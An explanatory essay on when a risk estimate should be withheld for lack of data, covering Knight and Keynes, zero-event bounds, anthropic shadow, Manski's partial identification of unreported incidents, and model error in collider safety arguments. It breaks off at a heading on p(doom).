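# Declining to estimate a risk when the data are missing

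## Risk, uncertainty and what it means to withhold an estimate

A risk estimate is a figure for how probable some harm is, usually over a fixed period or number of trials, such as deaths per million flights or the chance that a river floods in a given year. Insurers use such figures to set premiums, regulators use them when they license drugs and reactors, and governments use them to decide how much to spend on prevention. Most come from tests or records of past events. But sometimes nobody ran the tests or kept the records, or a company or state has them and will not show them. *Opacity* is a short name for all these cases where the person making the estimate lacks the data for it.

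Someone asked to estimate a risk without enough data can publish a best guess, publish a range, or decline to state a probability, which is called *withholding an estimate*. Engineers, economists, climate scientists and philosophers disagree about when withholding is right, and the disagreement has since reached the study of dangers from advanced AI. Much of the vocabulary used in this debate dates from 1921, when the American economist Frank Knight and the British economist John Maynard Keynes each published a book on the subject. Carlo Zappia writes in *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics* (2022) that before them economists had no proper analysis of uncertainty as distinct from risk.

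### Knight's three situations

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why profit exists. A business can plan for some losses without being able to predict each one. Champagne bottles burst in the cellar, for example, but a roughly constant share of them burst, so the producer adds the loss to the price like the cost of labour. The owner of a single building cannot average out the chance of fire, but an insurer covering thousands of buildings can. Knight reasoned that if all business hazards were like these, competition would turn them into ordinary costs and leave no profit, so profit must come from hazards that nobody can average out.

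He therefore separated three situations in which people speak of probability. In the first, they calculate it in advance. A perfect die has six faces and nothing favours any of them, so the chance of a six is one in six, and throwing the die a few hundred thousand times to check would be absurd. In the second, they take a frequency from records, as with fire. No principle gives the share of a city's buildings that will burn next year, so somebody has to count. Counting requires a *reference class*, the set of past cases that the estimator considers similar enough to a new case to supply a frequency for it. Buildings are never as alike as throws of a die, so insurers put much effort into dividing them into finer classes and adjusting the rate for the peculiarities of each.

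In the third situation, a manufacturer considers whether to enlarge the factory. The manufacturer can do some arithmetic, but the final judgement concerns a case with too few others like it to tabulate. Knight called such judgements "estimates". He used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and kept "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. In his sense, a risk is a possible harm whose probability someone can calculate or estimate from data. Later writers use *Knightian uncertainty* for a possible harm for which no well-grounded probability is available. Knight observed that people use "risk" for both in everyday speech.

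Summaries of this scheme tend to omit two points that matter for withholding an estimate. First, Knight saw "all gradations" rather than a sharp line between a uniform group of insured lives and a wholly unique act of judgement, and he doubted that the unique extreme ever occurs. Anyone can form a class by being lax enough about what counts as similar. Asking what share of factory extensions succeed is not quite meaningless, but Knight found it hard to imagine a manufacturer acting on the answer. Second, people do judge the odds in the third situation. The manufacturer forms an opinion of the outcome, then an opinion of how far to trust that opinion, and acts on both. The second opinion looks like a probability because it can be written as a fraction, but Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat it as an objective one.

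Townsend and colleagues (2024) read the scheme as three different questions: what is necessarily certain, what is actual, and what is possible at all. If that is right, the manufacturer's problem is more basic than a shortage of similar factories, because the manufacturer may not be able to list the possible outcomes. Opacity is often a less serious problem. Anyone can list what might happen to a ship or a reactor, but there is no count of how often each outcome has happened.

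### Keynes on probabilities without numbers

Keynes treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. It was the degree of belief in the conclusion that the evidence makes rational. In *The Measurement of Probabilities*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), he disputed the popular view that every such degree has a number, even when nobody can find it.

Keynes thought that many probabilities have no numerical value, and that some cannot even be ranked against each other. If a painting shows a mannerism typical of a certain artist, it is more probable that the artist painted it, but nothing in the evidence makes it two or three times as probable. Keynes was also prepared to argue that when the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally likely.

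Underwriters at Lloyd's of London would quote a rate on practically anything, but Keynes did not accept this as evidence that every risk can be estimated. His example was the *Waratah*, a ship that vanished in South African waters. Reinsurance rates on it rose from 75 per cent to 83 and fell back to 78 as search vessels sailed and unidentified wreckage turned up, and he could not believe that any of these figures followed from the evidence. A premium shows only that the underwriter thinks the probability is lower than the rate charged, and it may not show even that. Before the American presidential election of 1912, Lloyd's quoted 60, 30 and 20 per cent to insure against the victory of each of three candidates. A broker who sold equal cover against all three would take in 110 for every 100 paid out, and would not need an opinion about who was going to win. Knight had similar doubts, and according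 to *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, he regarded a policy against the postponement of a coronation as close to pure guesswork.

Keynes found a neater example in a lawsuit. A newspaper ran a beauty contest in which a theatre manager was to choose 12 winners from 50 finalists, and one finalist lost her chance because the organiser had not given her a fair opportunity to keep her appointment. An appeal judge was content to value that chance at the average, 12 in 50, or about one in four. But she had come first in her district, which made her chance better than that of finalists who had not, and nobody could say how much better or put a figure on the manager's taste. The court reached its number by leaving out part of the evidence, which Keynes called rough justice but did not complain of.

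Keynes also thought that people misuse the phrase "unknown probability". A traveller who has never seen the railway accident statistics may claim not to know the chance of dying on the journey, as if that figure already existed. In his view, the statistics would give the traveller a new probability, relative to the new evidence, rather than reveal the old one. If so, a person may withhold an estimate because no number corresponds to what they know, and not because they are hiding a number or have failed to find it.

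Keynes (1937) put the point more bluntly in *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his book of almost the same name. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. For the prospect of a European war, or the price of copper in twenty years, he saw no scientific basis for any calculable probability: "We simply do not know." He added that people have to act anyway, and do so by pretending that the present will last, that current prices sum up the future correctly, and that the majority knows better than they do. Such conventions can hold for years and then collapse within days. Zappia points out that by "not calculable" Keynes may have been ruling out only numbers, leaving room for the comparisons he had allowed in 1921.

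### Frequency and credence, randomness and ignorance

Part of the quarrel comes from two meanings of the word "probability". A frequency is a share of cases, such as the share of insured houses that burned. A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In *Truth and Probability*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey set aside the frequency theory to work out a logic of partial belief. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently gave credence a practical definition, as the most a person would stake on an event to win a given prize, divided by the prize. Somebody willing to pay at most 30 euros for a ticket worth 100 euros if it rains has a credence of 0.3 in rain. Leonard Savage gave the approach its standard axioms in 1954. Because the method works as well for a football match as for a coin, many economists after him thought that Knight's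 distinction no longer served a purpose.

*Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a paper from Australia's central bank, reports that the economists LeRoy and Singell take Knightian uncertainty to mean that there is no objective, publicly verifiable probability distribution, though an individual may still have a subjective one. On this reading, Knight was addressing what others can check, while the subjectivists were addressing what a person believes.

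The second distinction is between uncertainty due to randomness and uncertainty due to ignorance, which Knight illustrated with an urn. One man knows only that it contains red and black balls. Another knows that there are three red balls to every black one. If both have to bet on red, the first must treat the chances as even, while the second will put them at 75 per cent. The first man has the same credence, 0.5, as someone about to toss a fair coin, but looking into the urn would raise his to 0.75, whereas examining the coin would not change the other person's. The coin toss is uncertain because of randomness, which remains after all the obtainable facts are known. The first man is ignorant of the proportions, and counting the balls would remove that ignorance. Daniel Ellsberg found that most people prefer to bet where they know the proportions. Knight was less sure that the distinction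 is fundamental, since full knowledge of causes might leave no randomness, though he thought games of chance work as if randomness were real.

Opacity is ignorance, and it is often one-sided because someone else may already have the data. The factory extension is different because there was never anything to count. A harm can be a risk in Knight's sense for the company that holds the records and Knightian uncertainty for the public, which lacks them. Knight's reason for distrusting numbers, that the case is unique, therefore does not automatically apply when records are missing. Anyone who wants to withhold an estimate because of opacity needs a further argument.

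### The principle in three strengths

The advice to give no number when the data are missing can mean at least three things.

- **Weak form:** nobody should publish a probability for a harm without also publishing its basis, meaning the data, the reference class and the part that is plain judgement.
- **Middle form:** when the data needed for an estimate are missing, no probability should guide a public decision about the harm, even if its author frankly labels it a guess.
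- **Strong form:** when those data are missing, no credence about the harm is rational, whether or not anyone publishes it.

The weak form is a rule about disclosure. It permits any guess if its basis is stated, and few people object to it except where that basis is secret. The middle form governs the use of numbers in public. It does not cover what an official thinks in private or what a gambler bets. The strong form is a claim about rational belief. It is the hardest of the three to defend, because Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage all gave reasons to think that anyone who acts at all has credences, whether or not they want them.

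The strong form does not by itself imply the middle one. A person could agree that no credence is rational and still want a ministry to adopt a conventional figure so that it treats like cases alike, much as the court adopted 12 in 50. Ruling that out requires the further premise that public decisions may rest only on rational credences. The middle form also does not depend on the strong one. An official may reasonably have a credence of 0.03 that a dam will fail, and citizens who cannot check the figure may reasonably refuse to let it decide whether they must move house. LeRoy and Singell's reading of Knight fits this position well.

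Neither of the two founders, Knight and Keynes, can be safely cited in support of the strong form. Knight insisted that people do judge probabilities in one-off cases, and thought that even a judgement made in sheer ignorance may have to decide the matter if it is the best available. Keynes comes closer in 1937, but he was discussing wars and prices decades ahead, and his earlier work allows probabilities to be compared even where they can't be given numbers.

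All three forms are also matters of degree, as Knight's categories are. Data are hardly ever missing altogether, so "when the data are missing" needs a threshold. A workable threshold is that the risk is not *estimable*, meaning that the data and defensible assumptions together fail to confine the probability to a range narrow enough to affect the decision at hand. The threshold therefore depends on the decision. Evidence that places a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten may be enough to justify a cheap precaution but useless for pricing an insurance policy.

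### What withholding is not

Withholding an estimate is most easily confused with saying that the risk is zero or too low to matter. Those claims are themselves estimates and need data as much as any other. The confusion does harm because listeners may feel reassured when no estimate is given, and speakers may withhold one to reassure them.

Suspending judgement is a state of mind in which one neither believes nor disbelieves that the harm will happen. It is compatible with an exact probability. A roulette player can suspend judgement on whether the next spin will be red and still have a credence of 18/37 in it, the share of red pockets on a single-zero wheel. Conversely, an engineer may be privately convinced that a valve will fail but withhold an estimate because the test data belong to a client. The engineer's unpublished credence is permissible under the weak and middle forms, but irrational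 under the strong form if the engineer lacks the data too.

A report can also name a hazard without giving its likelihood, by stating what could go wrong and how. This is often the most useful thing to publish alongside a withheld estimate, and some rules for action require little more. In *The Precautionary Principle*, Nassim Taleb and colleagues (2014) hold that when an action carries a suspected risk of severe public harm, and there is no scientific near-certainty that it is safe, the burden of proof falls on those who propose it. They reserve the rule for harms that are systemic and could end in irreversible ruin. The rule is triggered by a named hazard and a lack of evidence for safety, but it still depends partly on probability, because "near-certainty" is a matter of degree and somebody has to decide when the evidence has reached it.

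### A flight without a training file

Suppose an airline's duty manager discovers an hour before departure that nobody can find the captain's training records. How probable is a fatal accident on this flight?

Such gaps occur. In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop crashed outside Buffalo, New York, and killed 50 people. The captain had left two failed flight tests off his job application, and the airline had still complied with the record-checking rules of the day, AINonline (2010) reported. In June 2026 Canadian police charged a former Air Canada captain who, they allege, flew more than 900 flights over 16 years on forged documents, according to KSHB's *Ex-Air Canada captain accused of flying for 16 years without proper license* (2026). A random certification check prompted the inquiry, officials told ABC News in *Air Canada pilot arrested for flying without proper license* (2026). These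 two cases can't establish how often captains fly with defective files, because no one knows how many such captains have never been caught by a check.

Airline flights belong to Knight's second situation because there are plenty of records, so the duty manager could quote the general accident rate, but the missing file is a reason to doubt that this flight is typical. Keynes gave a similar example, in which the historian Edward Gibbon worked out his prospects of life from actuarial tables. If Gibbon had called in a doctor, the tables would have stopped being the right guide to his case. His prospects would have turned out better or worse than before, and no equally exact figure would have replaced the old one. The duty manager may be able to say that the flight is more dangerous than most, depending on why the file is missing. A forged certificate would cast doubt on someone's training, but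 a fire in the records office would not.

The manager can now respond in several ways, which commit the airline to different things. "The flight is safe" gives a low estimate without evidence. "An untrained captain might mishandle an emergency" names the hazard. The manager may also think the chance of a crash is about one in 10,000 and not say so. Withholding an estimate means announcing that the airline will state no probability for this flight because it cannot find the captain's file. The announcement does not settle whether the plane should leave. A fixed rule of "no file, no flight" would ground it without any probability. Regulators have worked on the files themselves through the FAA's *Pilot Records Database* (2021), a rule that makes American carriers and other operators share pilot records electronically. In *Throw Out the Probability Models* (2012), Taleb observes that a passenger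 whose pilot admits to having a faulty map gets off the plane. That seems right, but the map is known to be faulty, while the missing file might show no problems with the captain.

The weak form allows the manager to announce the figure of one in 10,000, provided the manager also tells passengers that it is a guess and what went into it. The middle form forbids the airline to clear or ground the flight on the basis of that figure. Under the strong form, the manager should not even hold the estimate. But if asked whether a crash on this flight is less likely than heads on a coin toss, the manager would surely say yes, and reasonably, since even badly trained captains do not crash every other flight. The evidence therefore does place the probability below one half, and very likely a good deal lower. The strong form is defensible only as the much weaker claim that no *exact* credence is rational.

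## How data go missing and what can still be calculated

How the airline should interpret the captain's missing file depends on why it is missing, and the same is true of most risk estimates based on incomplete data. In some cases the harm has never happened, so there are trials to count but no accidents. In others it may have happened and left nobody to count it. The harm may also have gone unrecorded, or someone may have a record and refuse to release it. Some calculation is possible in all of these cases, but it rarely produces a single figure without an assumption.

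### A clean record

In the 1990s surgeons rapidly took up keyhole operations, and some of them reported series of patients without a single death. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them how little a short clean series proves. If each operation carries a risk p of some disaster, and the operations are independent of each other, the chance that n of them pass without one is (1 − p)^n. The higher the risk, the less likely such a run becomes. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest risk that the clean record leaves reasonably plausible:

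p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When a complication has not occurred in 100 operations, the exact upper 95 per cent confidence limit for its risk is 2.95 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of operations gives 3 per cent, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb because a surgeon had damaged a major blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 0.4 to 12 per cent.

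Such a limit means that if the risk were higher, a run of this length without an accident would have had less than one chance in 20. It is not a best guess, and it does not mean that the risk has a 95 per cent probability of being lower. Evidence of safety accumulates slowly, since bringing the limit down to one in a million takes about three million trials without an accident. The rule also assumes that the risk is the same every time, so a hundred operations by one careful surgeon are weak evidence about the next surgeon.

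A best guess needs a starting point, which statisticians call a prior: a spread of belief over the possible values of p before any data come in. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n trials without an event, the average value of p is then

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For 100 clean trials Laplace's rule gives 1/102, or about 0.98 per cent, a third of the upper limit from the rule of three.

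Laplace's prior is one of several that statisticians call "noninformative". Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compared it with two others that put more weight near 0 and 1. For the same 100 trials, one gives an estimate of 1/202 and the other gives zero. The choice of prior hardly matters when there are many events, but it largely determines the estimate when there are none. Before any data, all three priors also give even odds that p is above one half, which is absurd for a surgical complication.

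Winkler and colleagues would rather use what people already know. In their example, a dye that radiologists inject into patients causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000. If the first 167 patients given a new dye have no reaction, the rule of three puts the upper limit at 1.8 per cent, twelve times the old dye's rate. But if a doctor expected the new dye to resemble the old one, with a best guess of 0.15 per cent and only a 5 per cent chance of a rate above 0.75 per cent, the doctor's best estimate after the same 167 patients is 0.022 per cent and the 95 per cent limit is 0.11 per cent. The two limits differ by a factor of 16, entirely because of the doctor's prior belief. The doctor can defend that belief because there was an old dye, but for a hazard without a predecessor, someone would have to make it up. The statistician Peter Walley proposed reporting the range of results from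 a family of priors instead of choosing one.

Using the upper limit for one probability "to be on the safe side" can also make the risk that matters look too small. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder depended on how often the test gave false alarms, and it had never given one. Using the rule-of-three limit for the false-alarm rate put her chance of being ill at under 2 per cent. Using the paper's best estimate, one false alarm in 14,000, put it at about 5 per cent.

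### Disasters that leave no observers

Some disasters would have removed the people who keep the records. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this biases any estimate that scientists draw from the history of the Earth. In their simplest model, a gigantic volcanic eruption happens during some stretch of the past with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. People who exist today either had no eruption, which has probability 1 − P, or survived one, which has probability PQ. Among worlds with people in them, the share with an eruption in the past is therefore

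PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, survivors would infer a probability of about 0.09 from their own geology, and the true probability is 5.5 times that. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in probabilities estimated from history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that survivors tend to find too few eruptions in their past, but points out that survival is itself evidence. If deadly eruptions were frequent, life would probably have ended long ago, so its long survival counts in favour of a low rate. According to Thomas the two effects cancel. Suppose there have been n periods and k eruptions, all of which life survived. If p is the chance of an eruption in each period and q the chance of surviving one, the probability of this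 history is proportional to

p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k

The last factor does not depend on p, so it cancels in any comparison between two values of p. The best-supported value is k/n, the observed frequency, as it would be for a coin.

The shadow returns only if one divides this expression by the chance of surviving all n periods, (1 − p + pq)^n, which amounts to taking survival for granted before considering any evidence about p. The dispute is therefore over whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Thomas's answer is the natural one for anyone who thinks beliefs should rest on all of a person's evidence, but philosophers have not settled how to reason about one's own existence.

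His result gives little reassurance about new hazards, because four billion years of survival support a low rate of natural catastrophes but have no bearing on a technology that is ten years old. For natural hazards, it is better to look for evidence that a catastrophe would not have erased. Ćirković and colleagues note that telescope searches for asteroids now matter more to estimates of the danger than counts of craters on Earth.

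### Reports that nobody can see

More often, the harm happened and people survived it, but the records are incomplete. Suppose an automated system has been deployed 1,000 times. Reports are available for 700 deployments, and 7 of those describe a serious incident. The other 300 have no available reports, either because nobody kept a log or because the operator will not publish it. How many of the 1,000 deployments had a serious incident?

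The economist Charles Manski has worked on questions of this form since the 1980s. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, begins with the law of total probability, which splits the overall rate into a visible part and a hidden part. With x for the unknown rate among the unreported deployments, that gives

overall rate = (0.01 × 0.7) + (x × 0.3)

Without any assumption about the missing reports, x, the share of the 300 that had an incident, could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall rate therefore lies between 0.7 per cent, if none of the 300 had an incident, and 30.7 per cent, if all of them did.

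The width of this range, 30 percentage points, equals the share of reports that are missing. Even with a million deployments, the range would still run from 0.7 to 30.7 per cent if the proportions stayed the same. More data reduce sampling error, but this range narrows only when someone obtains the missing reports or learns something about why they are missing. Manski calls the approach *partial identification* because the data and assumptions narrow the answer to a set of values rather than a single value.

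Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a worst-case calculation for unanswered surveys in 1954, long before the method had a name. Manski recounts that Cochran later played it down because the resulting ranges were too wide to be useful. Whether a range is too wide depends on how it will be used, and some decisions would be the same for any value in it.

### Two ways to fill the gap

Analysts usually get from the range to a single number by assuming that the missing cases resemble the others. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that made data go missing. His work led to a scheme with three categories of missing data. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* defines data as missing *completely at random* if every case had the same chance of going missing. This is nearly true when a fire destroys files regardless of their contents. Under that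 assumption, x and the overall rate are both 1 per cent, the same as the rate among the reported deployments.

Data are *missing at random* if the chance of going missing depends only on things the analyst can see. The name is confusing because the condition is weaker than it suggests. Suppose large companies made 600 deployments and reported 500 of them, with 2 incidents, while small companies made 400 and reported 200, with 5 incidents. Small companies report less often and have more incidents. If reporting is unrelated to incidents within each group, the analyst can apply each group's reported incident rate to all its deployments. The estimate is then 0.4 per cent of 600 plus 2.5 per cent of 400, or 12.4 incidents, an overall rate of 1.24 per cent.

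In the last category, *missing not at random*, the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after such adjustments. This happens when an operator keeps quiet because there was an incident. In Rubin's scheme, a fire in the airline's records office would leave data missing completely at random, while a forged certificate would leave them missing not at random.

The available reports cannot show whether the assumption that data are missing at random is true, because they contain no information about the missing reports. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls the assumption "non-refutable". He considers it rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, in which chance alone determines which outcomes are unobserved.

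Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a seller who can conceal facts about a product but cannot lie about them. If products' quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every seller stays silent, buyers assume the average, 50. Sellers with scores above 50 then gain by revealing them. The remaining silent sellers average 25, so those above 25 reveal their scores too, and so on until only the worst have any reason to stay silent. Buyers should therefore take silence as a sign of very bad news, and sellers who foresee this disclose everything. Grossman (1981) made a similar argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

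If this argument applied perfectly to the 300 silent operators, every operator with a clean log would have published it. All 300 would then have had an incident, and the overall rate would be 30.7 per cent, the top of Manski's range. If silence were unrelated to incidents, the estimate from the same 700 reports would be 1 per cent.

Milgrom stated that the result requires free communication, an audience that can tell when someone is withholding something, and a seller who cannot misreport. Outside the model these conditions often fail. Publishing a log takes staff time and may give away trade secrets or invite lawsuits, even if the log is clean. Outsiders often don't know whether a log exists, so they can't distinguish an operator who never kept one from an operator with something to hide. An operator can also falsify logs that nobody inspects.

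The audience also needs a way to penalize silence. Milgrom's buyers can buy less, but people who live next to a chemical plant are not its customers, so they can't. A company that loses nothing when people suspect it has little reason to dispel their suspicion.

Penalties for withholding information do not always increase disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, raising the damages or the chance of detection makes the seller disclose less often. One plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation have less to fear from a silent seller.

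An operator's failure to report is evidence of bad news only to the extent that an operator with good news would have reported it. That depends on operators' motives, about which there is sometimes evidence. If past investigations showed that operators report one in four serious incidents, the 7 reported incidents would represent 28 actual incidents, and the overall rate would be 2.8 per cent.

### What an assumption costs

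Most useful assumptions are weaker than either of these readings. The table shows how several of them affect the deployment example.

| Assumption about the 300 unreported deployments | Overall incident rate | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% to 30.7% | It cannot fail |
| Their rate is at least as high as the reported one | 1.0% to 30.7% | The silent operators are unusually careful |
| Their rate is one to five times the reported one | 1.0% to 2.2% | The silent operators are unusually careful, or more than 15 of the 300 had an incident |
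| Operators report one incident in four | 2.8% | The reporting habit has changed since the investigations |
| Their rate equals the reported one | 1.0% | Silence has anything to do with incidents |

Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that a conclusion becomes less believable the more an analyst assumes. An analyst who assumes nothing gets the most credible answer but also the vaguest. Assuming that the hidden rate equals the reported one gives an exact answer, but few informed people need accept it. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) describes this as a dilemma that better data can ease but not remove. He blames researchers' taste for exact answers partly on incentives, because colleagues reward striking findings and the public rewards simple advice.

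Manski's law ranks assumptions by credibility, but he offers no scale for measuring it. The ranking is clear only when one assumption implies another. Anybody who accepts that the hidden rate is one to five times the reported rate must also accept that it is at least as high as the reported rate, so the second assumption is more credible. But neither "operators report one incident in four" nor "the hidden rate equals the reported rate" implies the other, so deciding which is more credible requires knowledge of the operators.

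One of Manski's methods compares groups. Suppose 400 of the deployments are in a country that requires reports. Operators there have reported on 380 of them and recorded 4 incidents, so the rate in that country lies between 1 per cent (4 in 400) and 6 per cent (24 in 400). The other 600 are in a country without such a law. Operators there have reported on 320 and recorded 3 incidents, so the rate lies between 0.5 and 47 per cent. If the true rate is the same in both countries, it must lie in both ranges, so it is between 1 and 6 per cent.

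Unlike missing at random, this assumption could have been refuted by the data. If the two ranges had not overlapped, the rates could not have been equal. But overlap does not prove that they are equal, and a law that forces operators to report may also make them more careful.

When several ranges are combined, the narrowest may add nothing. In Manski's example, the records of three doctors put their patients' chance of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.5 and 1. If the true chance is the same for all three, it lies between 0.5 and 0.6. The second and third ranges alone give that result, even though the first is the narrowest.

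A random audit can remove the need to guess why some operators did not report. Suppose an inspector picks 60 of the 300 deployments with no report at random and finds no incidents. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the rule of three then puts the incident rate among all 300 at no more than about 5 per cent, which makes the overall rate at most about 2.2 per cent.

### When a few events do most of the damage

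So far every incident has counted the same, but the decision often depends on the average loss, and some losses are thousands of times larger than others. Suppose a hazard costs £1 million in a normal year and £10 billion in one year out of 1,000. The true average is about £11 million a year. Fifty years of records have a 95 per cent chance of containing no £10 billion year, in which case the recorded average will be £1 million. If they contain one, the recorded average will be about £200 million. Either way, the estimate is wrong by a factor of more than ten, even though the records are complete and accurate.

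Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. In a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, no single observation matters much. *How Much Data Do You Need* (Taleb, 2018) calculates how many observations from heavier-tailed distributions would make the average as stable as 30 Gaussian observations do. The number is 120 for a Student T distribution with a tail exponent of 3, which is symmetric and has moderately heavy tails. It is 543 for a Pareto distribution with the same exponent, where all the extreme values lie on one side. For the Pareto distribution behind the "80/20" rule, in which a fifth of the cases account for four fifths of the total, the number rises by more than a billion, far more observations than any record of disasters contains.

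Taleb's figures concern averages, so they don't rule out estimating how often a heavy-tailed hazard strikes. A modest record may be enough to show that floods happen about once in ten years, but it cannot show how bad the worst flood will be.

Manski's bounds work for incident rates because a rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. If losses have no upper limit, a single missing report could contain a loss larger than all the reported ones combined, so the bounds set no upper limit on the average loss. An insurer can avoid this problem by capping its payouts, but a government usually cannot cap its losses because it has to deal with whatever happens.

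### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated probability also depends on the calculation being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters for very small risks. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A safety report gives the probability of X on the assumption that A is true, written P(X|A). What its readers need is

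P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose the report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and thinks that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has one chance in 1,000 of happening. The case where the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from *model error*, the possibility that the argument or model is itself wrong.

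The chance that the report is wrong may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if they all attracted as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though lives depend on it. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics well, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

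Their main case is the particle collider, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. An analysis for the collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, put the probability below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, more than a million times the stated risk. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued that the analysis was flawed because it made no allowance for observer selection. If Thomas is right, it needed none, but experts still disagree about a step in an argument that is supposed to be accurate to parts in a billion.

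*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an even smaller figure, from a physicist's spoken remark that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10^−40. No human argument is reliable enough to show that the risk people face is that small.

The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate, and their value of one in 1,000 is purely illustrative. Many flaws in a safety argument would not make its conclusion false. The formula therefore cannot give the true risk of a collider disaster, but it does show that a figure of one in a billion should not be taken at face value unless there is some reason to think that both the chance of a flaw and the danger given a flaw are extremely small.

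The formula requires less information when used in reverse. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the second term must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues knew of no argument that justified such a low figure.

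Independent arguments can shrink the second term. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge, so cosmic rays could be used to test whether they are safe. If that argument failed too, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. This matters little for larger probabilities, because the same allowance for error would move an estimate of 10 per cent only to about 10.001 per cent.

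When nobody can show which of many models is best, a range may be more honest than a single estimate. Several dozen groups run climate models, and researchers usually combine the results into one projection. The average tends to fit past data better than the typical model does, but Manski notes that this may be due to the algebra of averaging rather than skill. He would forecast with every credible model and keep all the results.

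### A test for whether a risk is estimable

A risk is estimable if its range is narrow enough to affect the decision, and the reader can use these calculations to check that in five steps.

1. State the decision, and the probability at which it would change, before looking at the data.
2. Work out the range that the data allow with as few assumptions as possible. For a clean record this runs from zero to about 3/n, and for hidden reports it is Manski's range.
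3. Narrow the range with further assumptions, the most credible first. Stop when an informed opponent could reasonably reject the next one.
4. Widen the range to allow for model error. If nothing is known about the danger when the argument fails, add the whole of P(not A) to the upper end and multiply the lower end by P(A).
5. If the probability from step 1 lies outside the range, the risk is estimable for this decision. If it lies inside, it is not.

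A regulator who would suspend the automated system if more than 0.5 per cent of deployments had serious incidents can decide from the 700 reports alone, without any assumption about the other 300. The rate is at least 0.7 per cent, and a 1 per cent chance of model error barely lowers that. A regulator with a limit of 40 per cent can also decide from the reports alone. With a limit of 5 per cent, the reports are not enough, because the possible rate ranges from well below the limit to well above it. If an audit of 60 of the deployments that did not report found no serious incidents, the upper end of the range would fall to 2.2 per cent, or about 3.2 per cent with the same allowance for model error, and the risk would become estimable. If the regulator cannot inspect any of these deployments and has no good evidence about why their operators did not report, the risk is not estimable at that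 limit.

The collider fails the test on the illustrative numbers. The report's figure of one in a billion is well below the acceptable 1.5 in ten million, but allowing for model error raises the upper end of the range to at least one in a million. A decision that depends on average losses will fail the test whenever reports are missing and losses have no upper limit, even if the frequency of incidents is well known.

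People will disagree in good faith about step 3, but they can also cheat there, either by rejecting every assumption to avoid giving a number or by accepting whichever assumption produces the number they want. Fixing the decision threshold first makes both kinds of cheating harder to hide. A failed test also shows which data are most worth pushing to obtain. For the regulator with the 5 per cent limit, access to 60 randomly chosen logs is more useful than 10,000 further deployments with the same share of reports missing.

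## The argument for withholding a number

A regulator who finds that a risk can't be estimated may still have a hunch about it, and could publish the hunch or act on it without making a mathematical error. One argument for keeping such hunches out of public decisions appeals to what a government owes the people it restricts, and another to what listeners take a number to mean. Critics have recently used both arguments against *p(doom)*, a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

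### A number that has to persuade a sceptic

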